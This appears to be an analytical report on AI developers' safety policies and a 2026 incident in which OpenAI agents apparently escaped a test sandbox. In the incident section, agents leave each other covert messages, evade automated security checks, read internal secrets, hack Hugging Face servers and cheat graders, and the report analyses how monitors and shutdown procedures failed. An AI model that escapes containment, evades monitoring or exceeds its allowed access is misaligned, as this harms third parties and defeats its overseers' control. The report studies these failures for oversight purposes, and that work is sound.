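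The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out Anthropic's plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are public goals, not binding commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Some are demanding, such as developing tests for weaknesses in its systems that outperform the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Others are easier, and Anthropic had met two by 2 April, five weeks after publishing version 3.0. It had launched a set of ambitious security projects and completed an internal report on data retention. Launching the projects doesn't by itself make anything safer, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

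Anthropic mainly defends the change by arguing that a promise nobody can keep offers little protection. Once it had to meet the requirement, the company would have had to break its promise, stop while less careful competitors continued, or define the protections so loosely that it could claim to have met them. Anthropic said it had considered easier definitions for its higher safety levels and rejected them because they would defeat the purpose of the policy. An honest account of what the company can and can't do gives governments better information than a standard it quietly reinterprets.

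The objection is that a commitment is most useful when it forces a company to do something expensive. Anthropic's history supports this. It built its ASL-3 classifiers because its policy required them, and it counts this as one of the policy's successes. Anthropic hopes that public goals will create the same pressure, but missing a goal embarrasses the company somewhat, whereas missing a binding requirement should stop a release. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it, which is reassuring about its intentions but describes a freedom it would have without any policy.

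The old policy was less firm than this contrast suggests. In May 2025, the month Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, version 2.2 of the policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it narrowed a requirement just as the requirement took effect, so Anthropic's binding rules could also change when they became inconvenient.

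On balance, the defence is convincing for protections that one company cannot provide alone, but weaker for those that are only expensive. The split also makes it easier for a company to move a measure from the first group to the second unnoticed. Outsiders therefore need a good account of what Anthropic is not doing, which its Risk Reports are meant to provide.

### Risk Reports and their reviewers

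Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that explains what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. The report covers all the models in use, unlike a system card, which covers one release.

The 186-page August 2026 report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment has eight parts. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models probably don't have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting nearly all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If it has, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

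Suppose the chance of undetected severe misalignment is 2% and the safeguards would fail against it 40% of the time. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. But a model that can hide its goals from tests is probably also better than average at evading monitors, so the safeguards may fail more often in the cases where they matter. The argument therefore depends heavily on models having little ability to act covertly.

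In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had expected little from these documents but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed much new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. The conclusions could still be wrong, and Anthropic still writes the report and chooses how to describe the risk.

Version 3.0 requires outside experts to review a Risk Report only under certain conditions, which Anthropic's models did not meet in February. Version 3.2 now also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, ask for an outside review. Anthropic must get the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

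METR has reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk that misaligned models had posed in July in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it had been low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker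 than the public evidence suggested.

The argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe gets weaker with each more capable model. Good safeguards or reliable alignment could remain effective as models improve, but METR found the evidence for them less convincing. Since July, Anthropic has released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions, so the result is less compromised than those terms might suggest. But the publication of one unfavourable review doesn't show that a company with a veto would allow others.

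METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made important redactions.

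The disagreement would be easier to settle if the threshold had stayed the same. Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research in version 2.1 of its scaling policy and clarified the wording in version 3.1, and the August Risk Report lists another update. The report also lists a change in version 3.3 to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which Anthropic revised to match more closely the danger it had in mind. It is hard to hold a company to a limit that it revises while its models are approaching it, though each change may be an improvement and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies for comparison.

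### The rewrite OpenAI promised

OpenAI's 2025 framework required protections during development, as well as before release, for any model that reached the Critical level. OpenAI had not yet decided what those protections should be, so the framework required it to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

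On 18 August 2026, eleven days after concluding that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. It wanted the framework to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and to reflect the environments in which models now operate. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Agents were the cause this time. The 2025 framework focused on putting protections in place before release, but OpenAI now had a model that could be dangerous while it was still in training.

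In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had not yet released the new version of its framework, so it made that decision under the existing one. It described the stronger protections in separate posts. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to make these practices official.

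On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. By early December, it had apparently not published a third version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's current rules for a Critical model are spread across the 2025 framework and several later posts, some of which describe what OpenAI is doing without committing it to continue.

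## Protecting models during training and internal use

In July 2026, during an internal test, several OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research prototype did most of this. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, so a pre-release check would not have covered it.

An agent can do harm well before release, when it may not have finished its safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out. Testers also lower its safeguards to measure what it can do. The least protected version of a model is therefore often one that only the company's staff ever run, on the company's own computers.

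Some failures appear only when people use a model for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model built for long tasks. The model misbehaved in new ways that the existing release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires developers to report serious incidents involving their most powerful models, but only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The framework OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to meet its legal duties covered released models, but it covered internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

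### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether they can find and use security flaws, so that it could choose the right safeguards. The agents had no direct internet access, and each was supposed to work on its own task. Instead they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for the answers.

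They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, played a smaller part.

The dates below come from Axios' summary of OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

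| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not stop the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which on-call staff traced to the message board | Let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service | Opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed cyber tests |
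| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Had not noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | Had not yet made the connection |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Began stopping the tests and investigating |
| 21 July | | Disclosed its involvement |

Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. During that time, the people at OpenAI who had the information were not the ones making the decisions. The leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant. Their repairs happened to erase it, but by 8 July the agents had built another.

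OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote "should have". The blog post's wording seems fairer, because an agent that reaches the internet from a closed environment shows that the environment doesn't work, whatever the agent does next.

Hugging Face's security staff caught the attack before OpenAI did. They had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

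### Safeguards that did not cover the tests

Customers use OpenAI's models with standing instructions, safety classifiers and an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off to test hacking ability. It later found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions can cut the rate at which a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the incident.

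That may be true, but a test of how well a model can hack can't use safeguards that stop it from hacking. A 100-fold reduction may also be too small for a company that runs many tests. Suppose a model attacks the infrastructure in 5% of runs without the safeguards and in 0.05% with them. Over 10,000 runs, the safeguards would cut the number of attacks from 500 to five, but a single attack may be enough to do damage.

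Monitoring doesn't have this drawback, because staff can watch a model without lowering its score. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in many of its large training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. But leaving the monitors off saved only computing power, which makes this the least excusable of the gaps.

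With the other protections missing, only the sandbox was left to contain the agents. OpenAI had tested it beforehand, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

Training had also made the behaviour more likely. In one run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed their environment for ways to cheat and contacted each other without permission, and some earned rewards for it. OpenAI found these trends only when it reviewed the records later.

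The test made things worse, because many of its tasks may have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and those that used the most reasoning tended to take the biggest risks. Many agents had already found the hidden text they needed but carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would require more. A few recognised that the others were doing something wrong and refused to join in.

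METR and Redwood Research, which investigated independently, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid people, The Next Web reports. This is mildly encouraging for human oversight, although the people who reviewed the alert in June let the test continue.

### Whether OpenAI kept its own rules

Four days after the disclosure, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported two complaints.

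One argument was that the prototype had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI's own framework required the company to halt development. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the plain reading was that the models had passed this threshold. But he accepted that the wording was open to dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough.

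OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. On 1 September OpenAI described Astra as its first Critical model, so it apparently never rated the prototype Critical.

The other complaint was about protections against misalignment for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already rated the model High for cybersecurity, a rating that requires these protections for large-scale internal use. In February, critics had accused OpenAI of skipping them for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the protections applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. Johnson responded in July that a model that hacks a company over several days clearly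 has that ability.

Johnson's argument is stronger, because the July models seem to have met the condition even if OpenAI's reading of February is right. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", but then the rule would have exempted the company's most dangerous use of the model.

Under the Critical rule, OpenAI doesn't have to apply its strictest protections for development until tests show that a model is Critical, but the tests themselves are dangerous. A safer rule would require those protections for any model that might plausibly reach the threshold, starting before the tests. OpenAI moved partway towards this with Astra.

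### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. It also deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from a few days of tests and expert opinion. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing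 one of its own models over cyber risk.

OpenAI stressed that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But Axios reports that on 19 July, in a separate test, another model from the same family found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to give itself administrator access. One escape can therefore make the next easier, even for a model that was not involved in the first.

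On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tried smaller runs and gathered more evidence that the models behaved well. It moved safety research to the new, more secure environments first, which delayed a significant amount of other work with Astra.

The company also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Before July, it had focused its monitoring on large training runs and staff use of its best models, which it considered the riskiest work.

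Staff also now have a deadline for responding to the monitoring system's most serious alerts. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June on-call staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation and didn't think they had one.

Software can do a lot in half an hour, and the alert may itself take that long to arrive, so an agent could have an hour before anyone stops it. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions by the agents over two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. But an hour is much shorter than the days the agents had in July, and OpenAI hopes eventually to shut down the most serious cases automatically.

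OpenAI insisted that these changes were more than a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its earlier decision to pause access to its long-running model partly supports this, but it introduced the broad monitoring requirement and the deadline only after the breach.

### Reporting misbehaviour

The earlier incident reports had depended on what OpenAI chose to make public. Another incident came to light in early September, after researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had never publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for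 reporting such cases.

OpenAI published the rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. They set out which examples of misalignment the company will report, how it decides and what each report will contain. OpenAI also released six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a way for staff to report safety problems internally. Employees can propose an incident for publication, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

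The framework is clearly better than having no rules, and most other industries took longer to start publishing their near misses. But it is voluntary, and the company's own panel settles disputes. Outsiders also kept reporting more incidents, and others came to light late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics in June, but the authorities learned of it only in September. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general counted at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents had escaped from test environments.

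### The second escape

The new procedures had their first serious test on 20 September, when a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the barriers and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

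OpenAI stopped the run in under three hours from the first sign of a problem, compared with almost eight weeks in the summer. The monitoring worked, but under OpenAI's own rule somebody should have paused the run within about half an hour of the alert. The software failure doesn't explain why a person who had seen the alert took so long.

OpenAI paused training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. It also decided to start a new run with better alignment training rather than resume training that model. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, OpenAI said it would continue only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

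OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. It also halts the output if the system itself fails, so a fault should no longer leave a run going as it did in September. The 35 seconds start only after a person or program decides to intervene, and in June the failure was in that decision.

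### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed safety documents, modeled on safety cases, for each continuation of a major reinforcement learning run. Companies in other safety-critical industries have long written such cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that safety cases cover training as well as release. It argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counts training as part of development.

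OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents. If OpenAI had written such a case for the run of 20 September, it would probably have claimed that the model could not reach the internet, that monitors would detect it if it did, and that software would then stop the run. The model did reach the internet, and the monitors detected it, but the software did not stop the run. Writing the case might have led somebody to ask when the company had last run a shutdown drill, which takes little effort.

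A safety case for training is harder to write than one for a finished product because training changes the model. The evidence describes the model at the time of testing, but after a few more weeks of reinforcement learning, the model may have new abilities or have learned to cheat in new ways. Redoing the safety case before each continuation of a run partly solves this problem, if the intervals are short enough. OpenAI doubts that it can make these cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unforeseen complications.

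### What has resumed

OpenAI later gave the dates of its second pause as 20 September to 1 October. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. Before restarting, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the barriers by looking for ways to break out of the virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. This is a sensible use of the models, although OpenAI also has to contain any model capable of finding weaknesses in the barriers.

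The company brought its new practices together on 18 November in an account with three stages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises them:

| Stage | Main protections |
|---|---|
| Research | No live internet access; isolated environments that teams of models try to escape from; monitoring of everything the most capable models do; an automatic pause if one reaches the internet |
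| Use by employees | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe actions, before it gets access to the internet and company systems |
| Public release | Further safety tests; a review of alerts from internal use; outside tests of the most capable models |

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before they move to the next stage. Employ­ees' use of a model was once largely a preview of the public release. Now the model must pass a separate test before employees can use it, and OpenAI considers the alerts generated during their use when deciding whether to release the model. The company said it had held back some models that were not ready, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

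The July prototype would not have reached the first of these reviews because it was still in the research stage. Protection at that stage depends entirely on the offline environment and the monitors, and OpenAI did not claim that nothing could get out. The safety documents it proposed in September would add a check during research if OpenAI made them compulsory.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had got loose, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations. In early August, Meta also disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party, according to a news article that Rep. Lieu's office (2026) reposted. An independent company testing the model for Meta had misconfigured its systems,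 which gave the model internet access.

In Meta's case, as in AISI's tests of Mythos 5, a tester had left a way to the internet open. OpenAI's models had no direct access and found their own way out. A checklist can prevent a mistake like the one Meta's tester made, but containing models that look for unknown flaws gets harder as they get better at hacking. In both kinds of incident, the model also treated strangers' systems as acceptable targets, which a checklist won't fix.

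METR had given a general warning before any of this became public. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was what it described as the first industry-wide assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of unpublished information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from sandboxes, inventing results or hiding what they had done.

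The total shows that sandbox escapes were a known problem in the same month that OpenAI's team first saw one and the tests continued. It doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because METR could count only incidents that the companies had noticed and agreed to share. A developer with good monitoring may well report more incidents than one with poor monitoring.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on developers to log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the most serious ones. The investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. METR admits that this could take weeks or months. By then the developer may have released the next model, so METR also suggests quicker, narrower inquiries that establish the basic facts.

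### Anthropic's training delay

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had admitted to break-ins of its own only a few weeks earlier. A few months before the statement, it had also walked back a pledge to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

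On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's two pauses, by contrast, came after models had escaped and interrupted work already under way.

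The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", estimated the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). Its forecasters' median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors aren't waiting. If the forecast is roughly right, the delay barely slows AI down, but it could still be worthwhile if Anthropic's staff use the time to fix problems they would otherwise have to fix during the run.

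Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. This gives staff some time to find problems before the model helps build its successor. At OpenAI, the agents first messaged each other on 12 May. Someone first noticed about two weeks later, and the company then took almost eight more weeks to stop them.

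## Which developers changed early and which late

Most of the changes described so far took place at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese developers also build reasoning models, and some of them released these models months before publishing any safety tests. There is no single ranking from fastest to slowest, though, because a company can change one process early and another late.

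### Measuring the lag

The lag is the number of days between a company shipping a new kind of model and publicly changing a given process:

lag = date of the public change − date of the release

Whether OpenAI changed early or late depends on which change is measured. It released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and published a system card for it the same day. It released the second version of its Preparedness Framework 215 days later, on 15 April 2025. It did not make monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning with tools on its most capable models until 18 August 2026, 705 days after o1-preview's release.

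The result also depends on which model's release the lag is measured from. The table below gives the lag to each company's first policy that dealt with misaligned models, measured both from o1-preview and from the company's own first reasoning model.

| Developer | Date of policy | Days after o1-preview | Days after its own first reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 October 2024 | 33 | −132 |
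| Google DeepMind | 4 February 2025 | 145 | 47 |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 215 | 215 |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | 342 | 184 |

Anthropic's lag is negative by the second measure because it had the rule before it had the model. OpenAI ranks last by that measure, behind xAI, which seems unfair because OpenAI went first and the others could study o1-preview and its system card before they released anything similar. Measuring every company's lag from the release of o1-preview avoids this problem but counts days when a company had no reasoning model to make safe.

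Neither version shows that reasoning models caused a change. Anthropic's October 2024 policy came out of a review of the previous policy's first year, so its 33-day lag is partly a coincidence. The lag also doesn't measure whether a new policy is thorough or vague.

### Four dates for seven developers

| Developer | First reasoning model | First card for it | First published tests of agents or deception | First policy covering misalignment |
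|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview) | Same day | March 2023 (GPT-4) | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | 24 February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Same day | March 2024 (Claude 3) | 15 October 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 19 December 2024 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | None found; mid-April 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2024 (Gemini 1.0) | 4 February 2025 |
| Meta | April 2026 (Muse Spark) | Test results by June 2026 | July 2024 (Llama 3.1 as a hacking agent) | Between December 2025 and June 2026 |
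| xAI | 17 February 2025 (Grok 3) | None found; 20 August 2025 for Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 (R1-Lite-Preview) | None found; safety tests of R1 on 17 September 2025 | None found | None found |
| Alibaba | 28 November 2024 (QwQ-32B-Preview) | None found | Disclosures by June 2026 | None found |

Four of the seven developers had tested models as agents, or for deception, before o1-preview. OpenAI, for example, let an outside group check whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. These companies already had people who knew how to run such tests when reasoning models arrived.

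The "by June 2026" entries are based on the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The institute stopped collecting evidence for it on 3 June. It noted more internal and external testing at Meta and a relatively open account of misaligned behaviour from Alibaba, so both must have existed by then. Before Muse Spark, Meta had released smaller research models that could reason, and counting those would move its first date into 2025.

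If a developer has not made a change, only its minimum lag is known. DeepSeek, for example, had gone 560 days without a policy on misalignment by 3 June 2026. Leaving such developers out of an average would make the industry look faster than it was.

The last column depends on what "covering" means. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the dangers named in each of the twelve published policies. It listed misalignment for Google DeepMind, and loss of control for xAI and the Korean company Naver. It listed neither for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose policies deal with misalignment as a condition attached to other dangers. A stricter test that counted only policies listed as naming one of these two dangers would include xAI but exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that publish the most research on the problem.

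xAI's early appearance says little about its practice. METR found no rules in its policy on how hard to push a model in testing, how often to test, or when to stop development. The policy does have numerical limits, which reviewers often ask for, but a number can be undemanding. One condition for release was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time and passed.

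### Cards that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental, had already tested it for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. A short card followed in mid-April. Outside experts complained that it did not mention the results of tests under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, and Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

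In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise at the 2024 Seoul summit to be open about its safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Calling a product "experimental" is a poor defence, since the word describes the company's plans for the product and not how many people can use it. Google had run tests, but it fell short on publishing them.

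OpenAI also hasn't always published a system card at launch. It had one ready for o1-preview on the first day, but it launched deep research on 2 February 2025 and published the system card 23 days later, when it widened access. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and called it the most intelligent model in the world, but published no card. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised this publicly. Both worked for competitors, though anyone could check the complaint. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The results appeared on 20 August, 42 days after the release, together with the final version of xAI's risk policy. A draft from February had said that it applied only to future models.

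DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with a detailed paper on how it trained the model and almost nothing on safety. It published substantial safety tests 240 days later, on 17 September, in a revised version of the paper in the journal *Nature*, whose reviewers had asked for more information. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and reported much better results when it switched on its separate filter for risky conversations.

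That second result has limited use because people had already been able to run R1 without the filter for eight months. DeepSeek also tested R1 mainly as a chatbot. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it as an agent that same month and found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

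Publishing a model card late does the most harm when the developer can't withdraw the model. If Google had found a serious problem in April, it could have changed Gemini 2.5 Pro for everyone that day. DeepSeek couldn't have recalled the weights people had already downloaded, so it could only have warned them.

### Where the companies stand in late 2026

Google has improved the most since its late model card. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a report comparing the model with Google's capability thresholds and explaining why the company considered the release safe. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had early access, and Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode also assessed the model. Google added protections to the agent in its Chrome browser. A second model can block actions the user didn't intend, Google limits which sites' data the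 agent can access, and the user must confirm purchases and posts. OpenAI gave Operator similar protections in January 2025.

OpenAI now publishes longer cards than Google and has the strictest published rules for research and training, most of which it wrote after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic publishes the most about its own doubts, but its binding promises are weaker than in 2023. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the promises to pause that earlier versions of its framework contained, and that OpenAI and Meta had weakened theirs.

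Meta was well behind other developers but has narrowed the gap. In December 2025 its framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but six months later it included provisions on loss of control. Meta now also rewards people who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. The institute's reviewers still found undisclosed thresholds, no tests for manipulation and no board authority over releases. They graded Meta before it admitted in August that one of its models had hacked a third party during testing.

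xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has gone the other way. It has a published policy and some test results, but the reviewers found no data on whether its models can automate AI research, and no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. In the summer of 2026 it failed to answer the institute's questions for the first time since the first edition of the index.

No Chinese developer had published a safety framework by mid-2026. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised one at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It did answer the institute's questions, and reviewers credited it with some ability to respond to incidents and some protection against threats from internal use. Alibaba has a safety team for its Qwen models and another in its security department. Reviewers thought Alibaba responded properly when one of its agents acted without permission. DeepSeek gave reviewers almost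 nothing to assess.

Chinese companies work under binding national rules and deal with their regulators directly, so they have less reason to publish voluntary policies. Some of the documents marked "none found" may therefore have been filed with regulators but not published. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation for this reason. But other developers and foreign users can't read such filings to check them, even though anyone in the world can download the models.

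### What the scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It gives seven outside experts public evidence and answers to a questionnaire. Each expert grades the areas they know, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute then averages the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The table also includes Foundation Model Transparency Index scores, which AIgazine lists for most of these companies.

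| Developer | Safety Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | 41 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C− | 31 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D−) | F | D− | Not scored |
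| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 (D−) | F | D− | 26 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D− | D | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F | F | 32 |

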